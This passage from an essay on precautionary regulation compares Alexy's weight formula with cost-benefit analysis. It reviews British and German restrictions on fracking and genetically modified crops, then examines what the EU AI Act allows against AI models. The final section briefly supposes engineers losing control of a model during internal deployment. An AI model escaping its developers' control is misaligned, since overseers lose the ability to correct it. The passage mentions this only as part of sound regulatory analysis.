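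Alexy tests the idea on judgments of the Constitutional Court. The court considered health warnings on cigarette packets a minor burden on tobacco companies and the health risks of smoking great. With equal abstract weights and reliable evidence, W is ¼, which fits the court's description of the result as obvious. The court also upheld the criminal prohibition of cannabis, although it thought the legislature's assumptions about the drug's dangers were uncertain and only "maintainable", which scores ½ for reliability. The interference with liberty was certain, so R₁ was 1. Even if the dangers were serious, the denominator would be only 4 · ½ = 2. Alexy infers that the court must have regarded the prohibition as no more than a moderate interference.

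Under the sliding scale of police law, a graver harm can justify action at a lower probability. As the cannabis case shows, Alexy's reliability score adds that a more severe restriction needs more certain evidence. An authority can therefore act early on weak evidence if the restriction is mild.

Courts do not calculate with this formula. Alexy himself says that the numbers only illustrate judgments about severity, importance and reliability, which lawyers have to defend with arguments. If one person rates a ban as serious and another rates it as moderate, the second score is half the first, and arithmetic cannot show who is right. Even scholars who accept the general approach disagree about the equation. *From constitutional discretion to the positivist weight formula* argues that it misrepresents how the rules of balancing limit a legislature's discretion, and proposes a different equation.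 The formula is still useful for finding out where two people disagree.

### One catastrophe, calculated twice

Suppose a small group of scientists estimates that a new technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in Britain, about 69 million people. They can describe how the disaster would happen but have little data. The government is considering a short pause, a moderate limit on use or a full ban.

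Cost-benefit analysis starts with the expected loss, which here is one ten-thousandth of 69 million, or 6,900 deaths. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so removing the risk is worth £13.8 billion. The analyst also needs to know how much of the risk each measure would remove and what it would cost, including the benefits people would lose. The following figures are invented.

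| Measure | Share of risk removed | Value of deaths prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | A quarter | £3.45 billion | £1 billion | £2.45 billion |
| Moderate limit | Half | £6.9 billion | £5 billion | £1.9 billion |
| Full ban | All | £13.8 billion | £40 billion | −£26.2 billion |

The pause comes out best, the limit is also worth having, and the ban costs far more than it gains.

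In Alexy's formula, the threat to life is serious (4), life has the highest abstract weight (4), and the evidence for the threat is merely not evidently false (¼), so the threat scores 4 · 4 · ¼ = 4. The developers' freedom is assumed to have an abstract weight of 2. The evidence that the restriction would affect this freedom has a reliability of 1, on the assumption that everyone knows it would.

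| Measure | Score of the freedom | Score of the threat | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | 1 · 2 · 1 = 2 | 4 | ½ | Justified |
| Moderate limit | 2 · 2 · 1 = 4 | 4 | 1 | Parliament may choose |
| Full ban | 4 · 2 · 1 = 8 | 4 | 2 | Disproportionate |

On these figures both methods allow the pause and reject the ban. The agreement is partly luck, as small changes in the assumptions show.

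#### Changing the probability

If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, removing it is worth £138 billion, and the ban becomes the best of the three measures, with a net benefit of £98 billion. If the chance is 1 in a million, removing it is worth only £138 million, and even the pause costs more than it is worth. An analyst who cannot tell which estimate is right can justify any or none of the measures.

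The scores in Alexy's formula stay the same in all three cases because it has no separate term for probability. R₂ measures how good the evidence is, not how likely the harm is. Scientists might have excellent evidence that a disaster is extremely unlikely, and a high reliability score would then make the threat look larger than it is. A careful judge would correct for this by treating the remote threat as less severe, but the formula does not specify by how much.

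This gap is also an advantage when nobody can justify a probability estimate. A court can find a warning plausible without claiming to know whether the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. It can also exclude a warning as unsupported as the one in the collider case, which would not reach even the lowest step of the scale. An economist has to assign even that warning a probability.

#### Changing the size of the disaster

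Under cost-benefit analysis, a disaster that kills 69 million people counts as 138,000 times as bad as one that kills 500. In Alexy's formula, both are serious and score 4, the highest value on its three-step scale. An explosion in a single factory could score 4, and the death of all eight billion people alive would score no higher.

Alexy allows for a finer scale with nine steps, from 1 for a very light interference to 256 for a very serious one. Suppose the death of everyone in Britain scores 256, and a full ban on one technology, which is serious but far from the worst thing a state can do to people, scores 64. If the other scores stay the same, the threat comes to 256 · 4 · ¼ = 256 and the freedom to 64 · 2 · 1 = 128. W is now ½, so the ban that was disproportionate on the coarser scale is justified, even though the technology and the evidence are the same.

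The finer scale raises the cap but does not remove it. Alexy rejects a continuous scale because people cannot give reasons for such fine distinctions between rights. Rejecting it is sensible for disputes between a magazine and someone it has insulted, but works badly for harms that differ by a factor of a million.

#### What both calculations leave out

The £2 million figure is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk to themselves, and people asked about this normally imagine that their children, friends and country would survive them. If nobody in Britain survived, there would also be no later generations there, and the calculation does not include that loss. Alexy's formula has no separate term for it either.

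Cost-benefit analysis also does not account for who pays. The pause has the same net benefit whether its cost of £1 billion falls on an entire industry or on one small company. Proportionality deals with this much better, as the Vattenfall and Bank Mellat cases show. However, the proportionality formula does not measure how much of the danger a measure removes. A pause that removed a hundredth of the risk would get the same score as one that removed nearly all of it, unless a judge noticed and lowered the score for the threat. Lord Reed's fourth question is better on this point, because the judge counts the importance of the objective only to the extent that the measure contributes to it.

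### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that strong versions of the precautionary principle fail before any of this weighing begins. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the familiar charge that the principle is paralysing and gives no direction, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

A medicines agency that withholds a new heart drug until every doubt is resolved protects some patients from side effects, but others die of heart disease while they wait. If possible harm is enough to require a restriction, the agency must both restrict the drug and avoid delaying it, because either choice could harm patients. Sunstein writes in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* that the precautionary principle bans what it also mandates. People overlook this contradiction when they consider only the danger of something new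 and not the danger of going without it.

The objection leaves out the weak versions of the precautionary principle, which, according to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, apply only to serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein's *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005) instead recommends balancing costs against benefits.

#### His own rule for catastrophes

Sunstein makes an exception for the worst harms. In his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for possible disasters to which officials cannot assign a probability. It draws on the maximin rule from decision theory, under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example above, the worst outcome of allowing the technology is that everyone in Britain dies. If the worst outcome of a ban is the loss of £40 billion, the ban is the maximin choice.

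He limits the principle because maximin alone would require people to spend any amount to avoid a remote disaster. He thinks officials should still look for the cheapest way to avert the danger and consider the risks their precautions create. Where they can estimate probabilities, he wants them to take the full expected loss seriously. He accepts that a society may pay somewhat more than that loss to avoid a catastrophe, as a homeowner pays an insurer more than the expected cost of a fire.

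This brings him closer to the defenders of precaution than his attack suggests. He also faces a version of the problem he identified. If the technology might prevent a different catastrophe, such as a pandemic, both allowing and banning it have a terrible worst outcome, and maximin gives no way to choose between them without some judgment about which outcome is more likely.

#### The replies

Defenders of precaution answer that hardly any law contains the principle Sunstein attacks. Even the Habitats Regulations and the rules for licensing medicines have limits. This is a good defence of existing statutes, but it does not help politicians who invoke precaution as a general reason to restrict whatever worries them.

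A second answer is that proportionality already requires authorities to consider the burdens of acting. Under German law, a possible harm is not enough to justify a ban, which must also be suitable, necessary and not excessive. The European Commission's criteria go further and require an examination of the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. An authority that follows these rules is not paralysed, because it must compare the case for acting with the case against it.

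But courts do not always count every burden. Proportionality best protects the people whose rights the state restricts, because they are the ones who sue. Sunstein worries mainly about harm to third parties, such as the heart patients who never receive the drug. In the nuclear case, the Constitutional Court treated the effects on Germany's energy supply as irrelevant to whether the law was suitable, because the law's aim was to reduce nuclear risk. People who breathe smoke from coal plants that replace the reactors are not parties to the case. A judge can weigh their health in the final balance only if someone raises it and the court is willing to second-guess parliament's energy policy. The second answer therefore rebuts the charge of paralysis but only partly addresses Sunstein's concern about third parties.

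Philosophers have tried to repair the principle itself. Daniel Steel responds to the objection that precaution is either vacuous or irrational by adding a requirement of consistency: nobody may use a version of the principle to justify a measure if the same version would also forbid that measure. Suppose the trigger is a plausible mechanism for killing a million people. The stipulated technology meets it, and a ban that costs £40 billion presumably does not, so the principle recommends a restriction. If the trigger is any possible harm to health, both the technology and the ban meet it, and the principle cannot be used. The repair works in the first case because the threshold of harm is high, which is one more reason for a legislature to state the threshold precisely.

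Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, restricts precaution to cases where maximin is reasonable. Officials must lack reliable probabilities, the other options must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and people must care relatively little about the gains they give up by choosing the safe option. He also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for a valuable technology, since people will care much more about giving up a cure for cancer than about giving up a slightly better weedkiller.

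### How far the two methods converge

The two methods give the most similar results where the law of proportionality is least controversial. If inspections protect patients as well as a ban on new pharmacies does, and burden pharmacists less, a judge will find the ban unnecessary and an economist will find it inefficient. Both will also reject measures that achieve nothing.

The two methods are also similar in the final balance, at least when the consequences are fairly well known. The nuclear judges reasoned much as an economist would. They compared eight and a half extra reactor-years with 262 and concluded that the additional safety was too small to justify the loss. British workplace law lies between the two methods. It compares costs with benefits, but favours safety by requiring gross disproportion between them before a safety measure can be rejected.

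The remaining differences matter more for a legislature than for a judge. Cost-benefit analysis ranks all the options to find the best one, while proportionality sets an outer limit and leaves the choice within it to politics. A measure can therefore be proportionate even if another would have done more good, and a court can uphold a pause without deciding that the state should have imposed it. In Germany, a citizen who wants the state to do more has to rely on the duty to protect, which sets a minimum well below the limit set by proportionality.

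For a catastrophe that is plausible but hard to quantify, neither method is reliable enough to use alone. A legislature could use cost-benefit analysis to compare measures across the range of probabilities that experts defend, and proportionality to check what each measure does to the people it restricts. In the stipulated case, the short pause passes both tests at the original estimate, and scientists could use the time to improve the evidence. If their warning becomes plausible rather than merely not evidently false, the threat scores 8 on the three-step scale, and parliament may choose even the full ban. If they find good evidence that the chance is only 1 in a million, the pause's expected benefits no longer cover its cost, and it should end.

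## How the two countries restricted fracking and genetically modified crops

A pause meant to last until the evidence improves will end as planned only if someone gathers the evidence and the authority is prepared to act on it. Britain and Germany both restricted fracking and genetically modified crops while scientists were still unsure how much harm they caused. Enough time has passed to see whether anyone did the missing research.

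### The British traffic light rule

Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, releases oil or gas by pumping fluid into deep rock at pressures high enough to crack it. The fluid can also reach a fault and make it slip, which causes an earthquake. This happened near Blackpool in north-west England in 2011, when the company Cuadrilla set off tremors of up to magnitude 2.3. Ministers stopped fracking and allowed it again in 2012 under a new safeguard, the traffic light system.

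The operator had to monitor tremors around the well. It could carry on injecting if they were below magnitude 0, which sensitive instruments can still detect. Between 0 and 0.5 it had to proceed with caution. At 0.5 or above it had to stop injecting for at least 18 hours and reduce the pressure in the well.

People at the surface would not normally feel a tremor of magnitude 0.5. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so a tremor of magnitude 2, roughly the weakest that people nearby notice, moves the ground about 30 times as much. The threshold was set well below the level at which anyone would suffer harm, so that it would serve as an early warning.

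This trigger is more precise than most precautionary triggers. An instrument provides the evidence, the consequence is automatic, and nobody has to estimate the probability of a damaging earthquake. But the rule protects people only if small tremors come before large ones and the tremors stop when the injection stops.

### Preston New Road

According to the BBC's *What is fracking and why is it controversial?*, Cuadrilla was the only company with consent to frack for shale gas, although the government had awarded more than 100 exploration and drilling licences. Its first well at Preston New Road in Lancashire caused more than 50 tremors in autumn 2018.

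Work on the second well began on 15 August 2019. Six days later a tremor of magnitude 1.55 exceeded the limit and Cuadrilla paused work, according to Power Technology's *UK government imposes moratorium on fracking*. The strongest tremor, of magnitude 2.9, came on 26 August, about three days after the last injection. It moved the ground roughly 250 times as much as a tremor at the limit would have. Several thousand people felt it and several hundred reported damage to their homes, according to an article on the website Resilience. The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, suspended fracking within hours.

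The operator had already stopped when this tremor happened, so stopping in response could not have prevented it. A rule of this kind needs a forecast of what the fluid already underground will do, but the regulator found, in its report on the first well, that current technology could not accurately predict the probability or magnitude of tremors. Prediction is difficult partly because a fault too small to show up in a seismic survey can still slip. The regulator wanted further detailed analysis of how the rock behaves under stress before it could judge whether fracking might resume, in Lancashire or elsewhere.

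### A moratorium until new evidence appears

On 2 November 2019 ministers announced a moratorium on fracking in England, which would last until "compelling new evidence" showed that fracking could be safe (UK Government, *Government ends support for fracking*). The government wanted shale gas extraction to be safe, sustainable and "of minimal disturbance to those living and working nearby".

Under the *Infrastructure Act 2015*, a company needs the Secretary of State's consent to frack at a depth of 1,000 metres or more, and may not frack at shallower depths at all. The moratorium, which has no statute of its own, is a presumption that the minister will refuse consent. The law still requires the minister to consider each application on its merits. In *Fry*, government policy could not weaken a planning permission that a builder already held, but a fracking company is in a weaker position because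 it still needs the minister's consent after obtaining its licence.

The condition for ending the moratorium is much vaguer than the traffic light rule. Ministers did not say how accurate a prediction would have to be, how strong a tremor residents should tolerate, or who would judge the evidence. DrillOrDrop (2019), a news site on onshore drilling, immediately noted these doubts and reported that some people saw the announcement as an electoral tactic.

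The government also did not make anyone responsible for finding the evidence. The industry's trade body, UKOOG, promised in its *Statement regarding the announced Government moratorium on fracking* (2019) to work with regulators to show that its members could operate safely. Scientists could reanalyse the old data and study wells abroad, but the most direct evidence about English shale would come from fracking it, which the moratorium prevented.

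#### Five weeks in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices rose, the government asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had changed. The survey found that forecasting these tremors was still difficult and that there were few new data. Liz Truss's government published that finding on 22 September 2022 but lifted the moratorium the same day. Keating, in *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England*, quotes the government's view that it was "appropriate to pursue all means" of producing more oil and gas.

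The business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, argued that the national interest justified more risk and disturbance, and that only more drilling would produce better data. The second argument was good, but it supported a few closely monitored research wells rather than a return to commercial applications. Truss resigned before any company could use the change. Rishi Sunak's government restored the moratorium on 27 October, again until compelling new evidence appeared.

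Seismologists had learned nothing in those five weeks that could explain either decision. As in the German nuclear exit, politicians had changed their minds about how much risk to accept. They were entitled to, but residents and investors who had taken the 2019 wording literally would have expected the decisions to depend on the evidence.

#### The position in December 2026

In June, the minister Whitehead (2026) confirmed to Parliament in *Fracking* that the moratorium still applies to existing licences in England. The UK Government (2026) told petitioners that the reason was still the difficulty of predicting and managing tremors.

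The Energy Independence Bill, introduced on 4 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026), would end new onshore oil and gas licensing in England, but it is not yet law. The law firm Travers Smith, in *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026), considers fracking effectively banned under the bill, whereas the journalist Hayhurst (2026) wrote in a headline that it "fails to ban fracking". The headline is closer to the legal position, because a company with an existing licence would still face only a ministerial presumption against fracking, which the next minister could drop.

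The bill also rests on different reasons, as ministers defend ending new licences mainly as part of the move to clean energy. A perfect method of predicting earthquakes would therefore not reopen licensing. Northern Ireland's Assembly passed a similar bill, which removes the power to issue onshore petroleum licences, according to The Journal's *‘Important milestone’ as Northern Ireland moves closer to fracking ban*.

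Both the English moratorium and the law behind it define fracking by the amount of fluid used. According to DrillOrDrop, the limits are 1,000 cubic metres per stage or 10,000 in total. A company that injects 900 cubic metres in each of ten stages uses 9,000 in total, so its operation falls outside the definition. *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (Hayhurst, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the energy minister, Martin McCluskey, distinguished such operations from fracking for shale gas, and that the government confirmed it would not ban them. Alison Hume, the MP for a North Yorkshire village where a company has proposed lower-volume fracking, wants Parliament to change the definition.

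A limit on volume has the advantage that officials can apply it before anyone drills, but it is only a rough guide to the danger because the size of a tremor also depends on the faults around the well. Preston New Road will not provide any more data about those faults. In June 2026 officials confirmed that the site must return to farmland by the end of the year, according to Hayhurst.

### Germany's four test wells

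The German parliament restricted fracking through a law of August 2016, which added section 13a to the Federal Water Act (*Wasserhaushaltsgesetz*). Since February 2017, the section has banned "unconventional" fracking, meaning fracking in shale, clay, marl or coal seams. German companies had fractured sandstone since the 1960s, and they may continue under stricter conditions. The main worry was that chemicals in the fluid, or the waste water coming back up, could pollute groundwater.

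To gather the missing evidence, the law allows up to four test wells for research into environmental effects, if the government of the *Land* (federal state) concerned agrees. A commission of six independent experts was to evaluate the tests and report every year from 2018. In 2021 the Bundestag was to review whether the ban was still appropriate, given the state of science and technology.

On paper, Germany's fracking law is better designed than the British moratorium because it defines the activity by the type of rock, allows research and sets a date for review. But no company applied to drill a test well, and none was drilled.

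This is largely because companies had little incentive to drill. A company would have had to pay for the well, win over a *Land* government and face local protests to produce knowledge that its competitors could also use. It had no assurance that parliament would let it sell gas afterwards. The federal government could have commissioned a well itself, but the law did not require it to.

The experts therefore based their 2021 report on the literature and on experience abroad. They thought careful monitoring and site selection could reduce the risks, but they had no results from German shale. The Bundestag left the ban unchanged. The ban also remained in place in 2022, when the loss of Russian gas led some politicians to call for fracking and the federal government refused.

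Defenders of the ban can reasonably reply that foreign wells already provide a good deal of evidence, and that a country trying to stop burning gas has little reason to look for more gas. The second point is about climate policy, though, and parliament could have made it without promising four wells and a review. Anyone who supported the ban because the effects of fracking on German groundwater were uncertain faced much the same uncertainty in 2021 as in 2016.

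The law also had no provision for a review with nothing to evaluate. Because the ban had no expiry date, it continued. If the ban had been set to lapse at the end of 2021 unless parliament renewed it, its supporters would have had a reason to get the wells drilled, although the companies would have had a reason to wait.

### The ban on MON810 maize

MON810 is a maize variety that the American company Monsanto modified with a gene from a soil bacterium. The gene makes the plant produce a toxin that kills corn borer caterpillars, which damage maize. The EU approved MON810 in 1998, and by 2009 it was the only genetically modified plant that farmers could grow in Germany.

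On 14 April 2009 the agriculture minister, Ilse Aigner, suspended that permission because the maize might harm various insects. She used a safeguard clause in EU law that the German Genetic Engineering Act also contains, according to the legal magazine Forum Recht. Several other EU countries had already banned the maize, while American farmers continued to grow it on millions of hectares.

Under the clause, a country may provisionally restrict an approved organism if new or additional information gives it detailed grounds for considering the organism a risk. The minister pointed to recent laboratory studies, one of which suggested that the toxin might harm ladybird larvae. Monsanto asked the administrative court in Braunschweig to suspend the ban, and lost in May 2009. The court accepted indications of possible harm as enough and did not require proof that the maize was dangerous.

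In September 2011, the European Court of Justice set a stricter test in a case about the French ban on the same maize. It held that governments had to use the emergency procedure in a different EU law, which requires urgency and a significant risk that clearly endangers health or the environment. A few laboratory studies on ladybirds would probably not have met that standard.

In 2015 EU legislators gave member states the power to exclude a genetically modified crop from their territory for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy or the wish to keep other farmers' crops unmodified. Germany used this power the same year to replace its provisional ban on MON810, which new studies of insects could have ended, with a lasting ban that did not depend on such evidence. The United Kingdom also used the power against MON810 that year, on behalf of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not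 England.

### The 2010 judgment on the Genetic Engineering Act

Other parts of the Genetic Engineering Act restrict how farmers may use modified crops that have already passed the EU's safety assessment. The government of Saxony-Anhalt, a *Land* with a major plant research institute, challenged them in the Constitutional Court. It objected above all to three rules:

- A public register lists where farmers grow modified crops. They must notify the authority at least three months before sowing.
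- Anyone who handles these crops must take precautions against substantial harm to people, the environment and neighbouring farms.
- A farmer whose modified pollen reaches a neighbour's field may have to pay for the neighbour's loss, even if the farmer did nothing wrong.

If modified material makes up more than 0.9 per cent of an organic farmer's maize, she has to label it as genetically modified and will probably get a lower price for it. According to Forum Recht, the liability rule makes the grower of the modified maize liable for her loss even if he kept the prescribed 300 metres from her field. If several growers are nearby and nobody can tell whose pollen it was, each can be liable for the whole loss. Saxony-Anhalt argued that insurers would not cover this risk, and that the register would help activists find and destroy the crops.

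The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) upheld all the challenged provisions. The court reasoned that genetic engineering intervenes in the basic structures of life, and that the consequences may be irreversible once modified material has spread. It held that parliament had "a particular duty of care" because scientists had not settled the long-term effects. Parliament also had broad discretion, because society and scientists were still debating how to regulate the technology.

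The EU had already assessed these crops and found no unacceptable risk, which gave Saxony-Anhalt an argument against further precautions. The court held that parliament may require precautions both before and after approval, because an authorisation is a forecast and cannot rule out unforeseen effects.

The court also held that the Act does not require farmers to exclude every risk with absolute certainty, because that would in effect ban crops that the law permits. Farmers must prevent the crops from spreading where possible and otherwise keep the spread to a minimum. Authorities may demand only what is necessary and reasonable in each case.

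The court noted that the register lets authorities monitor the crops and lets scientists study the same fields for long-term or unforeseen effects. Unlike either fracking ban, the register therefore helps to reduce the uncertainty that justifies it. Once the MON810 ban was in force, however, German farmers had almost no commercial fields to register.

The judgment strongly supports monitoring, liability and duties of care while the science is unsettled, but offers weaker support for prohibition. The court found the interference with farmers' rights considerable but tolerable, partly because farmers could still grow the crops.

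### Britain's farm-scale evaluations

Britain ran a large experiment before deciding whether to allow genetically modified crops. By the late 1990s companies were ready to sell seeds for crops that tolerate powerful weedkillers, so that a farmer could spray the whole field and kill almost everything except the crop. Conservationists feared that insects and farmland birds would lose the weeds they feed on. The industry agreed not to grow the crops commercially until the government had studied this risk.

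The farm-scale evaluations ran from 1999 to 2003 and covered beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape. Scientists divided each field in two and randomly chose which half to plant with the modified crop. The farmer sprayed each half as in normal commercial use. Because both halves had the same soil, weather and farmer, the scientists could attribute consistent differences to the crop and its weedkiller.

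The researchers used about 60 to 70 fields for each crop, which they had calculated would give them a good chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in the number of plants or animals. In each half of each field, they counted weeds, seeds and many kinds of invertebrates, including bees, butterflies and beetles.

The scientists published the results for the three spring-sown crops in October 2003. The genetically modified beet and spring rape had fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies than the conventional crops. Modified maize had more weeds and more of some insects. The results for winter rape followed in 2005 and again showed fewer of the broad-leaved weeds that matter most to wildlife. The scientists stressed that the differences came from the weedkillers, not from the genetic modification itself.

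In March 2004 the government announced that it would oppose commercial growing of the beet and rape if farmers managed them as they had in the trials. It accepted the maize in principle, subject to conditions. Bayer withdrew its maize variety within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic.

Critics of the maize result pointed out that most farmers had sprayed the conventional half with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to ban, so the modified half looked good by comparison. A later analysis found that the advantage would probably shrink without atrazine but not disappear. The trials also could not show whether the crops affected human health or had effects that take decades to appear.

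Within those limits, the research did what the government had commissioned it to do. It distinguished between crops that people had been debating as a single technology, and ministers treated them differently as a result. But the government had not said in advance how great a loss of weeds or insects would justify refusing a crop, so that judgment remained political.

### The Precision Breeding Act

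Gene editing, a newer set of techniques, can change a plant's DNA without leaving a gene from another species in it. In 2018 the European Court of Justice held that the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms covered such plants. Britain kept that rule when it left the EU, and Parliament changed it for England with the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023. The detailed rules for plants took effect in November 2025.

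The Act exempts an organism from the stricter rules if traditional breeding or natural processes could have produced the same genetic changes. Wheat can qualify if scientists have switched off one of its own genes. MON810 maize could not, because it contains a bacterial gene that traditional breeding could not have introduced. Before selling a precision-bred plant, the developer must get confirmation that it qualifies from the minister, whom a scientific committee advises. Food made from the plant needs a separate authorisation.

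Supporters argue that if breeders may produce a plant by crossing without a special licence, the same plant is no more dangerous when produced by gene editing. That is convincing for identical plants. Opponents reply that the test concerns how a change could have arisen, not whether it is harmful. Traditional breeding can also produce harmful plants, such as Lenape, a potato that American breeders developed in the 1960s and that was withdrawn from the market because it contained too much of a natural toxin. The separate food check deals with part of this problem, but environmental effects get less attention than under the old rules.

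### Measurement, authority, release and research

The restrictions differ most in how they could end and in who had to supply the evidence.

| Restriction | What officials or scientists measured | Who could impose it | What could end it | Who had to produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British traffic light rule | Magnitude of tremors near the well | Automatic under rules set by ministers | A pause of at least 18 hours | The operator |
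| British fracking moratorium | Whether anyone could predict tremors | The minister who grants consents | "Compelling new evidence" or a change of policy | Nobody |
| German fracking ban | Type of rock | Parliament | A new statute, after a review in 2021 | Nobody, though companies could apply to drill test wells |
| German ban on MON810 | Possible harm to insects | The agriculture minister | New findings at first, and a political decision since 2015 | The minister had to justify the ban, but nobody had to resolve the doubt |
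| British wait for the farm-scale evaluations | Weeds, seeds and invertebrates in divided fields | The industry, by agreement with the government | Completed trials and a ministerial decision | Scientists whom the government funded |

Only the farm-scale evaluations produced new research that settled the question behind a general halt, and only in that case had the government paid for such research. A licensing system gives applicants an incentive to supply evidence, and a general ban removes it unless the law offers a realistic way to return to the market.

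The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fracking rules, because a test well can cause the tremor or pollution it is meant to study, while scientists could count weeds in crop trials for a few seasons without doing lasting damage. That risk is a reason to drill few wells, far from houses and drinking water, and perhaps to accept that some questions will remain unanswered. It does not explain why Germany permitted four test wells but left companies to decide whether the research would happen.

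Precise measurement was not enough to make a rule effective. The traffic light rule had the clearest number, but it failed to prevent the strongest tremor because the danger continued after the operator had complied. The definition of fracking by volume is just as clear, but companies can plan their operations to fall outside it.

Who made the decision mainly affected how long a restriction lasted. One British minister could lift the fracking moratorium and another could restore it within five weeks, without a vote on a new law. Changing the German ban requires a majority in parliament. That requirement protected the ban during the 2022 gas crisis, but it would also protect the ban if good evidence showed it was no longer necessary.

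## What German and British law can already do about an AI model

Legislators wrote special rules for fracking and modified crops. Germany's rules on AI models come mainly from an EU regulation, the AI Act of 2024. Britain has no comparable statute, so a minister who wanted to stop a model would have to use laws that Parliament wrote for factories, consumer goods, company takeovers and emergencies.

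What German and British law can do about an AI model depends on the stage it has reached. During training, computers in a data centre process enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. The developer's staff may then use the model, which lawyers call internal deployment, before the company offers it to customers. Product law usually starts to apply when the company makes that offer. Some of the feared harms could happen earlier, for instance if a thief copied the parameters, or if engineers lost control of a model while using it to build the next one.

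### The compute presumption

The AI Act places its strictest duties for models on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can competently do many different tasks. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable of these models and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU.

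Nobody can measure such a risk before the model exists, so the Act uses training compute as a substitute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under the current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

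Engineers commonly estimate the figure as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros, and thought only a handful of companies were building such models.

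The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the presumption works. Before starting the main training run, the developer must estimate how much compute it will use. If the total will exceed the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model is an exception and will not be among the most advanced, but it must provide evidence, such as forecasts of the model's test results. It cannot avoid the classification by promising good safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

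This shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer, as a licensing system does. But the consequence is much milder, because a developer that meets its duties may release the model without approval.

The threshold also depends on how a model compares with other models rather than on how dangerous it is. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might therefore lose its classification because newer models had overtaken it, even though it would still be just as useful for that purpose.

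Once the Act classifies a model this way, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the model, as well as from selling or using it.

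### What the Commission can order

Article 93 of the Act, in force since 2 August 2026, gives the Commission its strongest powers over models. It may request that a provider mitigate a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

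According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may demand mitigation where its own evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The separate power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is harsher but lacks this condition, and applies wherever "necessary and appropriate". A court would be very unlikely to accept less evidence for the harsher measure, since proportionality favours requiring more. A developer facing withdrawal would probably argue that the Commission needs at least a substantiated concern, which resembles the standard in *Pfizer*.

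The Commission can get that evidence by evaluating the model itself or by appointing independent experts. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that in mid-2026 it was still consulting on the procedure for such evaluations. The Commission can also settle a case by making a provider's own commitments binding.

Withdrawal works well against a model that runs on the developer's computers, because the company can switch off access for European customers. If the company has published the parameters for anyone to download, the Commission can stop the company from distributing them further but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded, so an order made after release may come too late.

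#### AI systems and the German authorities

The Act treats an AI system, such as a recruitment program or a chatbot, separately from the model inside it. National market surveillance authorities can investigate a system if they have sufficient reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and impose a provisional ban if the company does not comply. Other member states and the Commission can object. Authorities can even act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

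A national authority has to exercise these powers. In February 2026 the German cabinet approved an implementing bill that gives most of the work to the Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*), which already supervises telecommunications and energy networks.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since July, reduced that agency's power over the largest developers. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, is now solely responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If a company's chatbot uses the company's own model, complaints about it go to the AI Office.

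The amendments also postponed many duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, so authorities will have fewer breaches to act on until then. Two new prohibited practices apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendments did not change the compute presumption.

### Whether the AI Act can stop a training run

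It almost certainly cannot stop the training of a new model. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before the company places them on the market or puts them into service. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exclusion survived the amendments. The definition of a general-purpose model also excepts models in development. The measures in Article 93 fit this reading, since a company can withdraw a model only after placing it on the market.

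Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with a complete exclusion. The developer may have to notify the European Commission before training begins, and must mitigate risks from development. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the main training run and that the developer must assess systemic risk throughout it.

The provisions can be reconciled. A company that intends to sell a model in the EU must prepare before it does so, and must be able to show that it managed the risks from the start. Until the model is on sale, the Commission can collect information but has no clear power to halt the computers. If the company never offers the model in Europe, most of the duties never apply.

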